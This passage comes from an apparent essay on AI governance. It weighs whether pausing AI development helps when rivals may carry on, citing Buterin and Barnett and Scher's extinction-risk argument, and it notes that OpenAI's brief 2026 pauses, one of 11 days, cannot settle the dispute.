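Pauses have a different weakness because rivals can carry on. A careful company that stops may let a less careful one overtake it, and lose the models it could have used for defence. Buterin makes a similar argument against slowing technology in general, though he grants that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far. Those who favour stopping reply that the alternative is worse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and nobody could repair that afterwards. If they are right, even a pause that some developers ignored could be worthwhile, provided it slowed the most dangerous projects and not just the most cautious ones.

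OpenAI's pauses in 2026 cannot settle that dispute. They were one company's decisions about its own training, and the only pause with a reported length lasted 11 days, which is too short to show whether rivals would respect a longer one or exploit it.
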